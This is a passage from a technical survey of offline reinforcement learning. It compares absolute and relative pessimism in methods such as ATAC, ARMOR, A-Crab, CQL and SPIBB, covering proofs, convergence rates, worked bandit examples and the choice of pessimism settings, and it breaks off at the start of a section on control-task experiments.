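By the performance difference lemma, the real gain scaled by $1-\gamma$ is $\mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi, Q^\pi)$. Write $\ell(f)$ for the critic's whole loss, including the penalty. Since $Q^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman equation, its penalty is zero, so $\ell(Q^\pi)$ also equals the scaled gain. Therefore

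$$(1-\gamma)\left(J(\pi) - J(\mu)\right) = \ell(Q^\pi) \;\ge\; \ell(f^\pi) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_\mu(\pi,f^\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $f^\pi$ minimises the loss, and the second because the penalty is never negative. So the actor's score is a lower bound on the real gain, scaled by $1-\gamma$. Copying $\mu$ scores zero and the chosen policy scores at least as much, so the chosen policy's real gain is at least zero. $Q^\pi$ has the same role in this proof as the true model had in the earlier one.

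Finite data add an error. By Proposition 6, the mixture $\bar\pi$ that ATAC returns satisfies, with high probability,

$$J(\mu) - J(\bar\pi) \;\le\; O\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)\,n}\right) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $d$ measures the size of the policy and critic classes, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is what the actor loses through incomplete optimisation. The first term is sampling error in the estimated gain. The second term arises because even $Q^\pi$ has a small measured Bellman error on a finite sample, of order $V_{\max}^2 d/n$, and the loss multiplies this error by $\beta$. Another critic can therefore overstate the gain by up to about this product and still have a lower loss than $Q^\pi$.

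The second term vanishes as the data grow if $\beta$ grows more slowly than $n$, written $\beta = o(n)$. If $\beta = \sqrt{n}$, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 records cuts both terms tenfold. A larger $\beta$ means less pessimism, and the guarantee weakens when $\beta$ is too large.

The bound does not depend on how good the learned critic is. Write $b_k$ for the Bellman error of the critic $f_k$, and $h_k$ for how much more highly $f_k$ values the action of a policy $\pi$ than that of the current actor $\pi_k$. Cheng and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, $\pi$ can beat $\pi_k$ by at most

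$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[b_k] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[b_k] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[h_k]\Big).$$

The first two terms are the critic's average Bellman errors on the data and on the situations that $\pi$ would produce. When $\pi$ is $\mu$, they are equal and cancel, leaving only the third term, which the no-regret update controls.

### How the two critics differ

An absolute critic would minimise its prediction $f(s_0,\pi)$ of the policy's total reward, with the same Bellman penalty. An identity gives the exact difference between this loss and ATAC's. It is derived here rather than cited, though its pieces appear in one of Cheng and colleagues' proofs.

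Apply the cancellation from the performance difference lemma to $g(s) = f(s,\pi)$:

$$(1-\gamma)f(s_0,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[f(s,\pi) - \gamma f(s',\pi)\right].$$

By the definition of $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, the average of $\gamma f(s',\pi)$ is $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\mathcal{T}^\pi f] - (1-\gamma)J(\mu)$. Substituting this, and adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(s,a)]$, gives

$$(1-\gamma)f(s_0,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\right] + (1-\gamma)J(\mu).$$

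The last term does not depend on $f$ or $\pi$, so the absolute and relative critics differ by exactly the average Bellman error on the data.

Any critic $f$ is the exact action value of $\pi$ under an altered reward function, $f(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s',\pi)]$. The average Bellman error, divided by $1-\gamma$, is the amount by which this alteration changes the value of $\mu$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of −0.01 means that the altered reward lowers the value of $\mu$ by 1. An absolute critic can reduce its loss by lowering the value of $\mu$ in this way, but in the relative loss this change cancels, just as it does when the model-based objective subtracts $J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

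The difference shrinks as $\beta$ grows, since the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The difference also matters only if it varies between policies. In the one-state example with $\beta = 10$, the average error of the worst absolute critic is −0.05 for every policy, so both forms take action 2 with probability 19%. But at $\beta = 0$, the absolute critic can predict a total reward of zero for every policy, which gives the actor no basis for choosing between them.

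### A reference that the data never covered

ATAC can compare a policy only with the one that collected the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues remove this restriction in ARMOR (Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning), which treats the relative objective as a game between the policy and an adversary that picks the model from the uncertainty set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$. Since the learner can query the reference for its action in any state, it can simulate the reference inside each model, even in states with no data.

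By their Theorem 3, there is a constant $c$ such that, if $\alpha \ge c\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ and the reference is in the policy class, then $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The condition on $\alpha$ is used only to keep the true model in the set, and the rest of the argument is the three-line proof.

The logarithm comes from bounding how much better any candidate model can fit the data than the true model does. For each candidate, the probability it gives to the recorded transitions, divided by the probability under the true model, averages 1 over possible datasets. This ratio therefore exceeds $|\mathcal{M}|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$, and the chance that this happens for any of the $|\mathcal{M}|$ candidates is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model's log-probability is within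 $\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ of the best candidate's. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 18.4. Fitting the rewards as well changes only the constant.

Unlike ATAC's bound, this one has no sampling error. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, attributes the difference to using a model. In ATAC, copying $\mu$ scores zero only on average, because the recorded actions are a random sample. In ARMOR, the learner evaluates both policies inside the same model, so the reference scores exactly zero against itself.

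Evaluating both policies inside the model also lets the learner in the five-cell example copy a reference that goes right, even though all the data come from going left. Running the reference inside the model effectively adds the missing states to the data.

The practical algorithm replaces the hard limit on misfit with a penalty. It trains one neural network model and two critics, and each iteration has three steps.

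1. The model and critics update together to make the policy look worse than the reference, with penalties for critics that violate the Bellman equation inside the model and for models that fit the recorded data poorly.
2. The actor takes a small step to improve its score.
3. Both the policy and the reference run inside the model, starting from recorded states, and the states and actions they produce join the pool for later training.

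If the penalty for poor fit is zero, the model no longer has to match the data, and the policy learns to imitate the reference.

### Weak, strong and robust improvement

To compare such guarantees, Bhardwaj and colleagues say that an algorithm has policy improvement if its policy is no worse than the reference, up to an error that vanishes as the data grow. The improvement is weak if the reference has to be the behaviour policy, and strong if it can be any policy in the class, even one that did not collect the data. It is robust if it holds for a range of settings that the user knows in advance.

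Improvement is robust in both ATAC and ARMOR, but weak in ATAC and strong in ARMOR. According to Cheng and colleagues, methods based on absolute pessimism can also guarantee improvement over $\mu$, but only with a well-chosen setting. Robustness matters because an offline learner can't safely try different settings. An ATAC user can start at $\beta = 0$, deploy the policy, and raise $\beta$ step by step until performance drops.

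### What breaks the guarantee

**The reference is outside the policy class.** The second line of the proof fails because the learner cannot choose the reference. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this happened on benchmark datasets of human demonstrations, where neither ATAC nor the methods they compared it with outperformed the demonstrators. The demonstrators may have acted on earlier events, while the learned policies saw only the current state. If the class contains a policy that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the reference under every model in the set, the learned policy is also at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the reference.

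If no reference policy is available, ARMOR can first train one to imitate the data, but the guarantee is then, strictly speaking, only that the learned policy does no worse than this imitation policy.

**The truth is outside the set.** This breaks the third line. Suppose model 2 is true in the four-policy example, but the learner has excluded it. Under model 1, D beats R by 6, so the learner switches to D and loses 0.5. The true model may be excluded because the radius is too small or because the model class never contained it. In the second case, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest widening the radius to include the closest model and accepting a loss that depends on how close it is, but warn that an ordinary measure of closeness may not be enough. A model that is nearly right but gives zero probability to something that happened once has an infinite misfit, so no radius would include it.

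For ATAC, the corresponding failures occur when $\beta$ is too large for the amount of data or when the critic class does not contain the true action values.

**The adversary is too weak.** If the search for the worst model misses model 2, the result is the same as if the set had excluded it. If the search always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true minimum, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, but nobody can easily check this for neural networks. Petrik and colleagues showed that finding the worst case can be intractable even for a single policy. Training can also be unstable. When Cheng and colleagues computed the critic's targets only from slowly updated copies of the critics, as is common, the Bellman error diverged. Training became stable when they gave half the weight to targets from the current critic.

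**The actor has not finished learning.** A policy that starts far from the reference may still have a negative score when training stops. ATAC's guarantee applies to the mixture of policies from all rounds, but people usually deploy the last policy or the best checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues know of an efficient no-regret update only for linear critics with a matching class of policies, so the neural-network version has no formal guarantee.

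The starting point matters most when the reference visits states that the data don't cover. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried starting ARMOR from a policy that imitated the reference's actions at the recorded states. On some datasets the result was far worse than the reference, because its actions at those states reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. Learning a correction to add to the reference's action worked much more consistently.

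A learner can guard against unfinished training by keeping the reference whenever the final score is negative. This check does not help when the adversary is weak, because the score is then too high.

### Earlier safe methods

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simpler way to stay safe, called SPIBB. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. Where the count is below a threshold, it copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value in the estimated model. If the baseline takes three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the third is rare in the data, SPIBB leaves the third at 20% and gives 80% to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

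Laroche and colleagues prove that the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, up to an error that shrinks as the threshold rises. But the threshold needed to guarantee a small error is very high. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, where no return exceeds 1, their formula for keeping the loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence gives a threshold of about 8 million records per state-action pair. In practice they treat the threshold as a setting to tune, and at practical values the proof offers little assurance.

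In tests that were each repeated 100,000 times with new datasets, SPIBB did better than the existing methods, both on average and in the worst runs. One variant is allowed to take rarely seen actions less often than the baseline does. It was even safer in practice, although it has no proof of safety.

They also criticise Petrik and colleagues' shortcut of assuming that the learner knows the effects of the baseline's own actions exactly. If the baseline takes every action some of the time, this assumption amounts to trusting the whole estimated model. The traditional safety test did no better, since it rejected every new policy in their experiments.

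Behaviour regularisation can also give weak improvement. It penalises a policy for differing from $\mu$, and a large enough penalty makes the policy imitate $\mu$. ATAC does something similar if its critic class contains every function. In the one-state example, the term $5.6\,\delta^2/\beta$ penalises distance from $\mu$.

The two approaches differ when the critic class is smaller. If every critic in the class gives two actions the same value, ATAC can move probability from one to the other without changing its objective, while a penalty on distance from the reference policy discourages the move. Cheng and colleagues argue that such penalties don't depend on the rewards and so tend to be too conservative. They also note that the proofs for SPIBB and similar methods cover small, finite problems but no longer hold when the methods use neural networks.

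### Conservative Q-Learning and the order of the game

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) has a loss much like ATAC's, but it does not have the same guarantee. The method also lowers the critic's values for the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. As *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, fully evaluating each new policy would be expensive, so CQL instead uses a policy that approximately maximises the current critic. This changes the order of the game. Without the Bellman penalty and CQL's extra regularisation, the two problems are

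$$\text{ATAC:}\ \ \max_\pi \min_f\ \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right], \qquad \text{CQL:}\ \ \min_f \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\right].$$

ATAC searches for a policy that scores well under every critic, while CQL first finds a critic that gives no policy a high score and then derives its policy from that critic.

Cheng and colleagues show that this loses the guarantee at $\beta = 0$. For any critic, the maximum over policies is at least zero, because $\pi$ can copy $\mu$. A critic that gives all actions the same value makes the maximum exactly zero, while one that gives an action a strictly higher value than the others in a recorded state makes it larger. CQL therefore ends up with a critic that gives all actions the same value, so any policy could be derived from it.

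Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. The opponent's safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Every reply to it breaks even, including always playing rock, so working out that strategy does not tell a player how to play safely.

The comparison is limited because no one would normally run CQL without the Bellman penalty, and the two methods may choose the same policy in some simple problems. CQL also has a guarantee, since each policy in the sequence maximises a lower bound on its value. Bhardwaj and colleagues list CQL among the methods with an improvement guarantee over the behaviour policy. But according to Cheng and colleagues, CQL lacks a guarantee that holds at every setting.

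Changing how a conservative method updates its value estimates can restore some protection against doing worse than the behaviour policy. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) replace CQL's one-step Bellman update with one that uses several consecutive steps of the recorded data. This pulls the value estimates towards those of the behaviour policy. They show that the resulting policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, and that the method is less prone to excessive pessimism.

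## How does the size of the uncertainty set affect each form?

A policy that never does worse than its reference may still perform far below the best policy the data could support, and the size of this gap depends on the radius of the uncertainty set. If the radius is well chosen, both forms perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover, and their proven rates are nearly the same, but they fail in different ways if it is poorly chosen.

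### Rates at the best setting

For the absolute form, the standard to beat is a theorem by Xie and colleagues. Their learner keeps every value function whose measured Bellman error is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, its shortfall from a rival policy $\pi'$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

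where $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\Pi|$ are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. The coefficient $C$ compares the size of Bellman errors on the situations that $\pi'$ produces with their size on the data. The theorem assumes realisability for every policy, and also completeness, which means that for any function $f$ in the class, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, belongs to the class too.

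The full theorem also applies when the data only partly cover the comparison policy $\pi'$. Suppose $\pi'$ spends 2% of its time in states that hardly appear in the data, which makes $C$ enormous. The bound can then account for those states in a separate term, which depends on how much time $\pi'$ spends there and how much the functions in the set differ on them. The learner does not have to choose which states to separate, because the split is used only in the proof.

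No efficient algorithm is known for this learner, which would have to find the worst function for every policy. Xie and colleagues also analyse a practical variant, Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration (PSPI), which replaces the hard limit $\varepsilon$ with a penalty and improves the policy in small steps over $T$ rounds. The optimisation error shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$. But each round adds another critic to the formula for the policy, which enlarges the class of possible policies, so the statistical error grows as $(T/n)^{1/3}$. The two errors balance at $T = n^{2/5}$, for an overall rate of $n^{-1/5}$. If the value functions are linear, the policy class does not grow with $T$ and the rate improves to $n^{-1/3}$.

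ATAC, the relative method that uses a critic, also reaches $n^{-1/3}$ under realisability and completeness. Cheng and colleagues obtain this rate with $\beta$ proportional to $n^{2/3}$. In a rough calculation, the penalty holds the critic's squared Bellman error to about $1/\beta$, so the error itself is about $\beta^{-1/2}$. A larger $\beta$ reduces that error but magnifies the sampling noise in the penalty to about $\beta/n$. The two are equal when $\beta = n^{2/3}$, which makes each $n^{-1/3}$.

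These exponents reflect how each algorithm enforces the Bellman equation and which policies it searches. They have little to do with whether it subtracts a reference, so they don't show that the relative form is better than PSPI. Cheng and colleagues fix the size of ATAC's policy class in advance, and they note that ATAC would have PSPI's rate if its class grew as PSPI's does. They also say that a version of ATAC with a hard limit would reach $n^{-1/2}$.

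Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023), in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recover the faster rate without giving up an efficient algorithm. Their method, A-Crab, keeps ATAC's relative objective and changes the penalty. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 have a root-mean-square size of 0.1 but an average of zero, and only averages enter the exact formula for the difference between two policies' values. Penalising squares is therefore stricter than necessary. A-Crab's penalty is

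$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{W}}\ \left|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w(s,a)\,(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)\right]\right|.$$

The weights $w$ are needed because a small average error on the data is not enough. If $w(s,a)$ is the ratio of the rival's visits to the data's, the weighted average is the critic's average error on the state-action pairs the rival would visit. The comparison with a rival involves two average errors, one on the data and one on the rival's visits. Neither exceeds the penalty, so $\beta = 2$ is sufficient, and the shortfall then shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$.

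A-Crab does not need completeness because it uses a plain average, which requires no correction for noise. ATAC uses the squared error, and its noise correction is accurate only if the class is complete. A-Crab's coverage condition is also milder, but it does require the class $\mathcal{W}$ to contain the rival's true weight function. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the coverage condition with a two-action example. When their parameter is 0.01, one action appears in one of every 10,000 records, and the rival takes it 1% of the time. The largest ratio of the rival's frequency to the data's is therefore 100, but A-Crab's bound depends on the root-mean-square ratio over the data, which is only about 1.4.

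Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem on which ATAC, with $\beta$ proportional to $n^{2/3}$, falls short by an amount of order $n^{-1/3}$, so a better proof could not remove the slower rate for that choice of $\beta$. Whether another choice would do better on the same problem remains open. The practical version of A-Crab differs from the theoretical one. It uses both penalties together, because the combination worked better, and it adds a limit on the weights, which they chose for each dataset from eight values. In the comparisons they plot, it earned higher returns than ATAC and varied less between runs.

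ARMOR, which compares policies inside a model, also reaches $n^{-1/2}$ at a well-chosen radius. The theorem of Bhardwaj and colleagues concerns the exact solution of the game, so the fair comparison is with the constrained learner of Xie and colleagues. In ARMOR's sum of coverage terms, $\sqrt{C(\pi')} + \sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the reference's term can dominate. Suppose the rival's coefficient, $C(\pi')$, is 4. With the behaviour policy as the reference, the sum is 2 + 1 = 3. With a reference whose coefficient is 100, the sum is 2 + 10 = 12, and the learner needs 16 times as many records for the same bound. If the reference policy visits parts of the problem that the data don't cover, its coefficient can be infinite. The learner is still no worse than its reference, but the theorem no longer limits how far it can fall short of a better policy.

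| Method | Form | Error shrinks as | Records needed for a tenfold smaller error | Main assumptions, besides a covered rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained search | Absolute | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | Realisability, completeness, unlimited computing |
| PSPI | Absolute | $n^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 times | Realisability, completeness |
| ATAC | Relative to $\mu$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times | Realisability, completeness, fixed policy class |
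| A-Crab | Relative to $\mu$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | Realisability, a class containing the rival's weights |
| ARMOR | Relative to any reference | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | True model in the class, covered reference, exact solution |

Jiang and Xie note that the relative form has a practical advantage, because a difference can be numerically more stable to optimise than an absolute quantity.

### One bandit at every radius

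A problem with one state and three actions is small enough to solve exactly at every radius. The numbers are invented. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's estimates happen to be correct.

| Action | True and estimated reward | Times tried | Half-width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 60 | $0.129\,r$ |
| 2 | 0.7 | 30 | $0.183\,r$ |
| 3 | 0.9 | 10 | $0.316\,r$ |

Each interval has half-width $r/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times action $a$ was tried and $r$ sets the size of the uncertainty set. The set contains every combination of rewards inside the three intervals, cut off at 0 and 1. The behaviour policy $\mu$, which is also the reference, takes the actions in proportion to their counts, so it earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.48.

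The absolute learner picks the action with the highest lower end. At $r = 1$ the lower ends are 0.17, 0.52 and 0.58, so it picks action 3. The relative learner starts from $\mu$ and shifts probability only where the shift is sure to produce a gain. Moving probability from action 1 to action 3 gains at least 0.58 − 0.43 = 0.15 per unit, the lower end of action 3 minus the upper end of action 1. Moving it from action 2 to action 3 could lose 0.30 per unit, since action 2 might be worth as much as 0.88. So the relative learner moves action 1's 60% to action 3 and leaves action 2 at 30%.

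| $r$ | Absolute choice | Earns | Relative choice | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Action 3 | 0.90 | Action 3 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 to 1.35 | Action 3 | 0.90 | 30% action 2, 70% action 3 | 0.84 |
| 1.35 to 1.50 | Action 3 | 0.90 | Copies $\mu$ | 0.48 |
| 1.50 to 3.83 | Action 2 | 0.70 | Copies $\mu$ | 0.48 |
| Above 3.83 | Any policy | 0.30 to 0.90 | Copies $\mu$ | 0.48 |

Once $r$ reaches 1.35, the intervals for actions 1 and 3 overlap, and the set includes a model in which all three actions are equally good. Under that model, no policy improves on $\mu$. At $r = 3.83$, the lower ends of all the intervals have reached zero. Every policy then has a worst case of zero, so all policies tie under the absolute criterion. The absolute learner might therefore take action 1 and earn 0.30, which is less than $\mu$ earns.

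So only the relative form has a floor, but it is the more cautious of the two at moderate radii. Between $r = 1.35$ and $r = 3.83$ it does not improve on $\mu$, while the absolute form earns 0.70 or more. These radii are not unusual, since the ordinary 95% Hoeffding interval corresponds to $r = 1.36$, where the absolute learner earns 0.90 and the relative learner returns $\mu$ unchanged. At the same confidence level, the relative learner would earn 0.84 with four times as much data in the same proportions, and 0.90 with twelve times as much.

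The relative learner is more cautious here because the intervals are independent. Subtracting the reference policy's value from the new policy's cancels any uncertainty they share, but here they share it only to the extent that both give probability to the same action. For the remaining probability, the learner has to allow for the new action being worse than it looks and the old one being better.

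The radius in the theorem of Xie and colleagues can be large enough to make the absolute form collapse. When the class is realisable, that radius is $139\,V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With a million records, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a modest logarithm of 50, it is about 70. A value function that is zero everywhere has a measured squared error of at most 1, so if the class contains it, it belongs to the set for every policy, and every policy has a worst case of zero. The radius would not drop below 1 until there were about 70 million records.

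ATAC's proven guarantee is hardly more useful at this size. Even if its unstated constant is 1, the sampling error in its improvement bound is about 71, when no policy can be worth more than 100. The direction in which each method fails as its setting changes carries over to practice, but the theorems' constants don't indicate the setting at which failure begins.

### The shape of the set

The meaning of a radius depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, study absolute pessimism with a family of set shapes, in one-step problems where the reward is linear in known features. A box-shaped set gives the familiar rule of choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound. A ball-shaped set, which limits the sum of squared errors rather than each error separately, gives the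 rule of Xie and colleagues.

Li and colleagues require an uncertainty set to contain the truth with high probability and to have no members far from the truth. The learner's loss is then at most the largest distance between a member and the truth, multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy. A ball's radius must grow with the square root of the number of features to contain the truth, while a box only needs to grow logarithmically. With one state and a hundred actions, the resulting bound is ten times looser for the ball than for the box. Up to logarithmic factors, the box's guarantee is at least as good as that of any other shape in the family.

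For the comparison between absolute and relative pessimism, though, the ball is instructive. Suppose the set contains all rewards with $\sum_a n_a (R(a) - \hat R(a))^2 \le r^2$, where $\hat R(a)$ is the estimate. As long as the limits of 0 and 1 do not interfere, the worst case lowers the absolute score of a policy $\pi$ by

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}},$$

and lowers its relative score by

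$$\frac{r}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)} - 1}.$$

The sum equals 1 when $\pi = \mu$ and is larger for any other policy. Its square root is the coverage coefficient in A-Crab's bound. Whether the learner moves away from $\mu$ depends on how fast the deduction grows as it does so, so the relative learner is not necessarily bolder, even though its deduction is always the smaller of the two. Under the relative form, the deduction grows in proportion to the size of the step, so a small step is worthwhile only if the gain per unit of step exceeds a threshold. Under the absolute form, it grows with the square of the step, so some small step towards a better action is always worthwhile.

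In the three-action example, the relative learner can improve on $\mu$ up to $r = 2.27$ with a ball-shaped uncertainty set and up to $r = 1.35$ with a box, though the two radii do not represent the same level of confidence. With the ball at $r = 4$, the relative learner copies $\mu$ and earns 0.48, while the absolute learner chooses the three actions about 27%, 50% and 23% of the time and earns 0.64. The absolute learner can rank policies until $r = 5.31$, when the set first includes a model with zero reward for every action.

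### When the set misses the truth

When the estimates are noisy, a small uncertainty set can exclude the truth, and then neither form has a guarantee. Small radii looked harmless in the three-action example because its estimates were exact.

The example that introduced pessimism shows the danger. Action 2 succeeded in four of its five tries, but its true success rate was 0.30. A behaviour policy that takes the three actions in proportion to their counts earns 0.65. With half-widths of $r/\sqrt{n_a}$ again and $r = 0.2$, the lower end for action 2 is 0.71, which exceeds the upper ends of both other actions. Both learners therefore switch entirely to action 2 and earn 0.30. Subtracting the reference does not help, because action 2 is better than the reference under every model in the set.

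Above $r = 0.32$, the absolute learner switches from action 2 to action 1 and earns 0.70. The relative learner earns almost the same, but above $r = 0.47$ it goes back to copying $\mu$. The absolute learner keeps choosing action 1 until $r = 0.71$, then switches to action 3 and earns 0.65. The intervals do not contain all the true rates until $r$ reaches 1.12, so in this case the best radii for both forms are too small for the theory's guarantee to apply. Containing the truth is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since it is enough that the set excludes no model that would have improved the decision.

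The data alone are not enough to determine whether a learner is in this favorable position. If the radius is too large, the relative learner does not improve on the reference policy, and if the radius is too small, it can lose most of the reward the reference policy was getting.

### Comparing β with α

A higher $\beta$ in ATAC acts like a smaller radius, and $\beta = 0$ acts like an unlimited one. It is therefore safer to set $\beta$ too low than too high, while for ARMOR's $\alpha$ the safer error is a value that is too high.

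ATAC's proven safe range requires $\beta$ to grow more slowly than $n$, while ARMOR's requires $\alpha \ge c\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$, which does not include $n$. Part of this difference arises because ARMOR's misfit is a sum over all the records, while ATAC's Bellman error is an average. With a million candidate models and a 1% chance of failure, ARMOR's threshold is 18.4, ignoring the constant $c$. Per record, this is 0.0018 with 10,000 records and 0.000018 with a million. Expressed as an average, ARMOR's threshold shrinks as $1/n$, as does the noise in ATAC's penalty.

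If we rewrite ATAC's penalty as a sum, its coefficient is $\beta/n$, which the condition requires to tend to zero. The two methods still differ, because ATAC's critic can accept a small penalty in exchange for a gain elsewhere in its objective, so some error remains for any positive $\beta$ and disappears only in the limit. ARMOR's hard limit keeps the true model in the set at a fixed $\alpha$, so there is no such error to remove. The practical version of ARMOR loses this advantage because it also uses penalties, averaged over small batches of records, and 18.4 cannot be entered as a setting in its code.

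A-Crab's safe range is $\beta = o(\sqrt n)$, which looks narrower than ATAC's, but the units again differ. Even the true action values have a measured error on a finite sample. This error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ when averaged and $1/n$ when squared, so the same $\beta$ multiplies a larger error in A-Crab. With a million records and constants ignored, the safe range ends somewhere below 1,000 for A-Crab and below 1,000,000 for ATAC. The best rates come from settings of 2 for A-Crab and 10,000 for ATAC.

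The $\beta$ that best lets ATAC compete with a good comparator policy also weakens its safety guarantee. At $\beta = n^{2/3}$, the possible loss against $\mu$ shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, whereas any $\beta$ up to about $\sqrt n$ would make it shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. A-Crab avoids this trade-off, at least in theory, because $\beta = 2$ gives the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for both guarantees.

Xie and colleagues prove that the absolute form is nearly as good as the behaviour policy, with a loss that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. But the result holds at the one radius they specify, which depends on how closely the function class can approximate the truth. They leave the case where this approximation error is unknown to future work.

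### Choosing a setting without a simulator

In most of machine learning, a user would settle such questions by trying several settings and comparing the results on held-out data. In offline reinforcement learning, the held-out data come from the behaviour policy rather than from the policies being compared.

The direct remedy is to reweight the recorded sequences by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. This stops working when the sequences are long. If the data come from choosing between two actions at random and the new policy is deterministic, only about one recorded sequence in a million matches it for all of the first 20 steps. The alternative is to estimate the new policy's value with another learned function, but that function has its own settings to tune.

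Jiang and Xie reduce the difficulty to the seemingly trivial problem of choosing between two candidate value functions when one is known to be exactly right. The standard methods cannot do this even with good data, because separating a function's true Bellman error from the noise takes an additional class of functions to estimate that noise. Other methods can make the choice, but one of them, a tournament that compares functions in pairs, needs a more demanding kind of coverage. Jiang and Xie also report a proof that no method can reliably estimate a policy's value from realisability and ordinary coverage alone.

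The remaining option is to test policies by deploying them. Cheng and colleagues observe that such trials are often expensive but rarely forbidden outright, especially if the tested policy is no worse than the one that collected the data. The relative form's floor helps here because it gives an ATAC user a safe starting point at $\beta = 0$, from which to raise $\beta$ one deployment at a time. The absolute form has no such starting point, since its policy is arbitrary at one extreme and relies entirely on its estimates at the other.

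The procedure has drawbacks that the guarantee does not cover. If returns lie between 0 and 1, estimating one policy's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 episodes by Hoeffding's inequality, and testing ten settings would take ten times as many. The user also has to deploy a policy that does badly to learn that $\beta$ is too high.

The size of each reduction in $r$ also matters. In the noisy three-action example, a user who starts at $r = 2$ and halves it each time would see the relative learner earn 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 and then 0.32, skipping the range where it earns 0.70. Dividing by $\sqrt 2$ would find the improvement at $r = 0.35$, one step before the failure. The absolute learner happens to do better when $r$ is halved, earning 0.65, 0.65, 0.70 and then 0.30, but its user could not have known beforehand that $r = 2$ was a safe starting point.

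With neural networks, safety at small $\beta$ depends partly on engineering choices. Near $\beta = 0$ the data barely constrain the critic, and Cheng and colleagues had to cap the size of its weights to keep training stable across all values of $\beta$. A softer penalty on the weights was less reliable. They also train the actor against only one of their two critics, because using the lower of the two estimates, as a popular online algorithm does, made training cycle between the critics at small $\beta$. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that ARMOR's protection covers only the degree of pessimism, and that users still have to tune every other setting.

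Some recent methods vary the degree of pessimism during or after training. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second, more pessimistic policy during training. It sets the pessimism coefficient to 1 in every test environment but gradually reduces the permitted distance between the two policies to zero, on the grounds that a learner needs less additional pessimism as it improves. Using one coefficient avoids choosing a value for each environment, but the schedule is fixed in advance, so it responds to training time and not to gaps in the data.

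*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) postpones the decision until the learner can interact with the environment. Its method trains a pool of 100 policies offline. One experiment used two simulated robots with two datasets each. It trained an optimistic and a pessimistic policy from the pool online for 100,000 further steps each, on either the original task or a new one. The better policy depended on the online task. So if a policy will keep learning after deployment, even a perfect method of choosing the radius from the offline data could choose the wrong one.

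## What did experiments on control tasks find?

In theory, the two forms of pessimism do about equally well at their best settings, and the relative form does better than its reference over a wider range of settings. Experiments on simulated robots can test both claims. Most of them use D4RL, a collection of offline datasets from 2020. In three of its tasks, hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, a simulated body earns reward for moving forward quickly, and in the first two the episode ends if the body falls. In four others, a robot hand twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. The datasets are named after the policies that collected them. "Medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data is everything recorded while training up to that level, and "medium-expert" data mixes medium and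 expert data.

### One program, two critics

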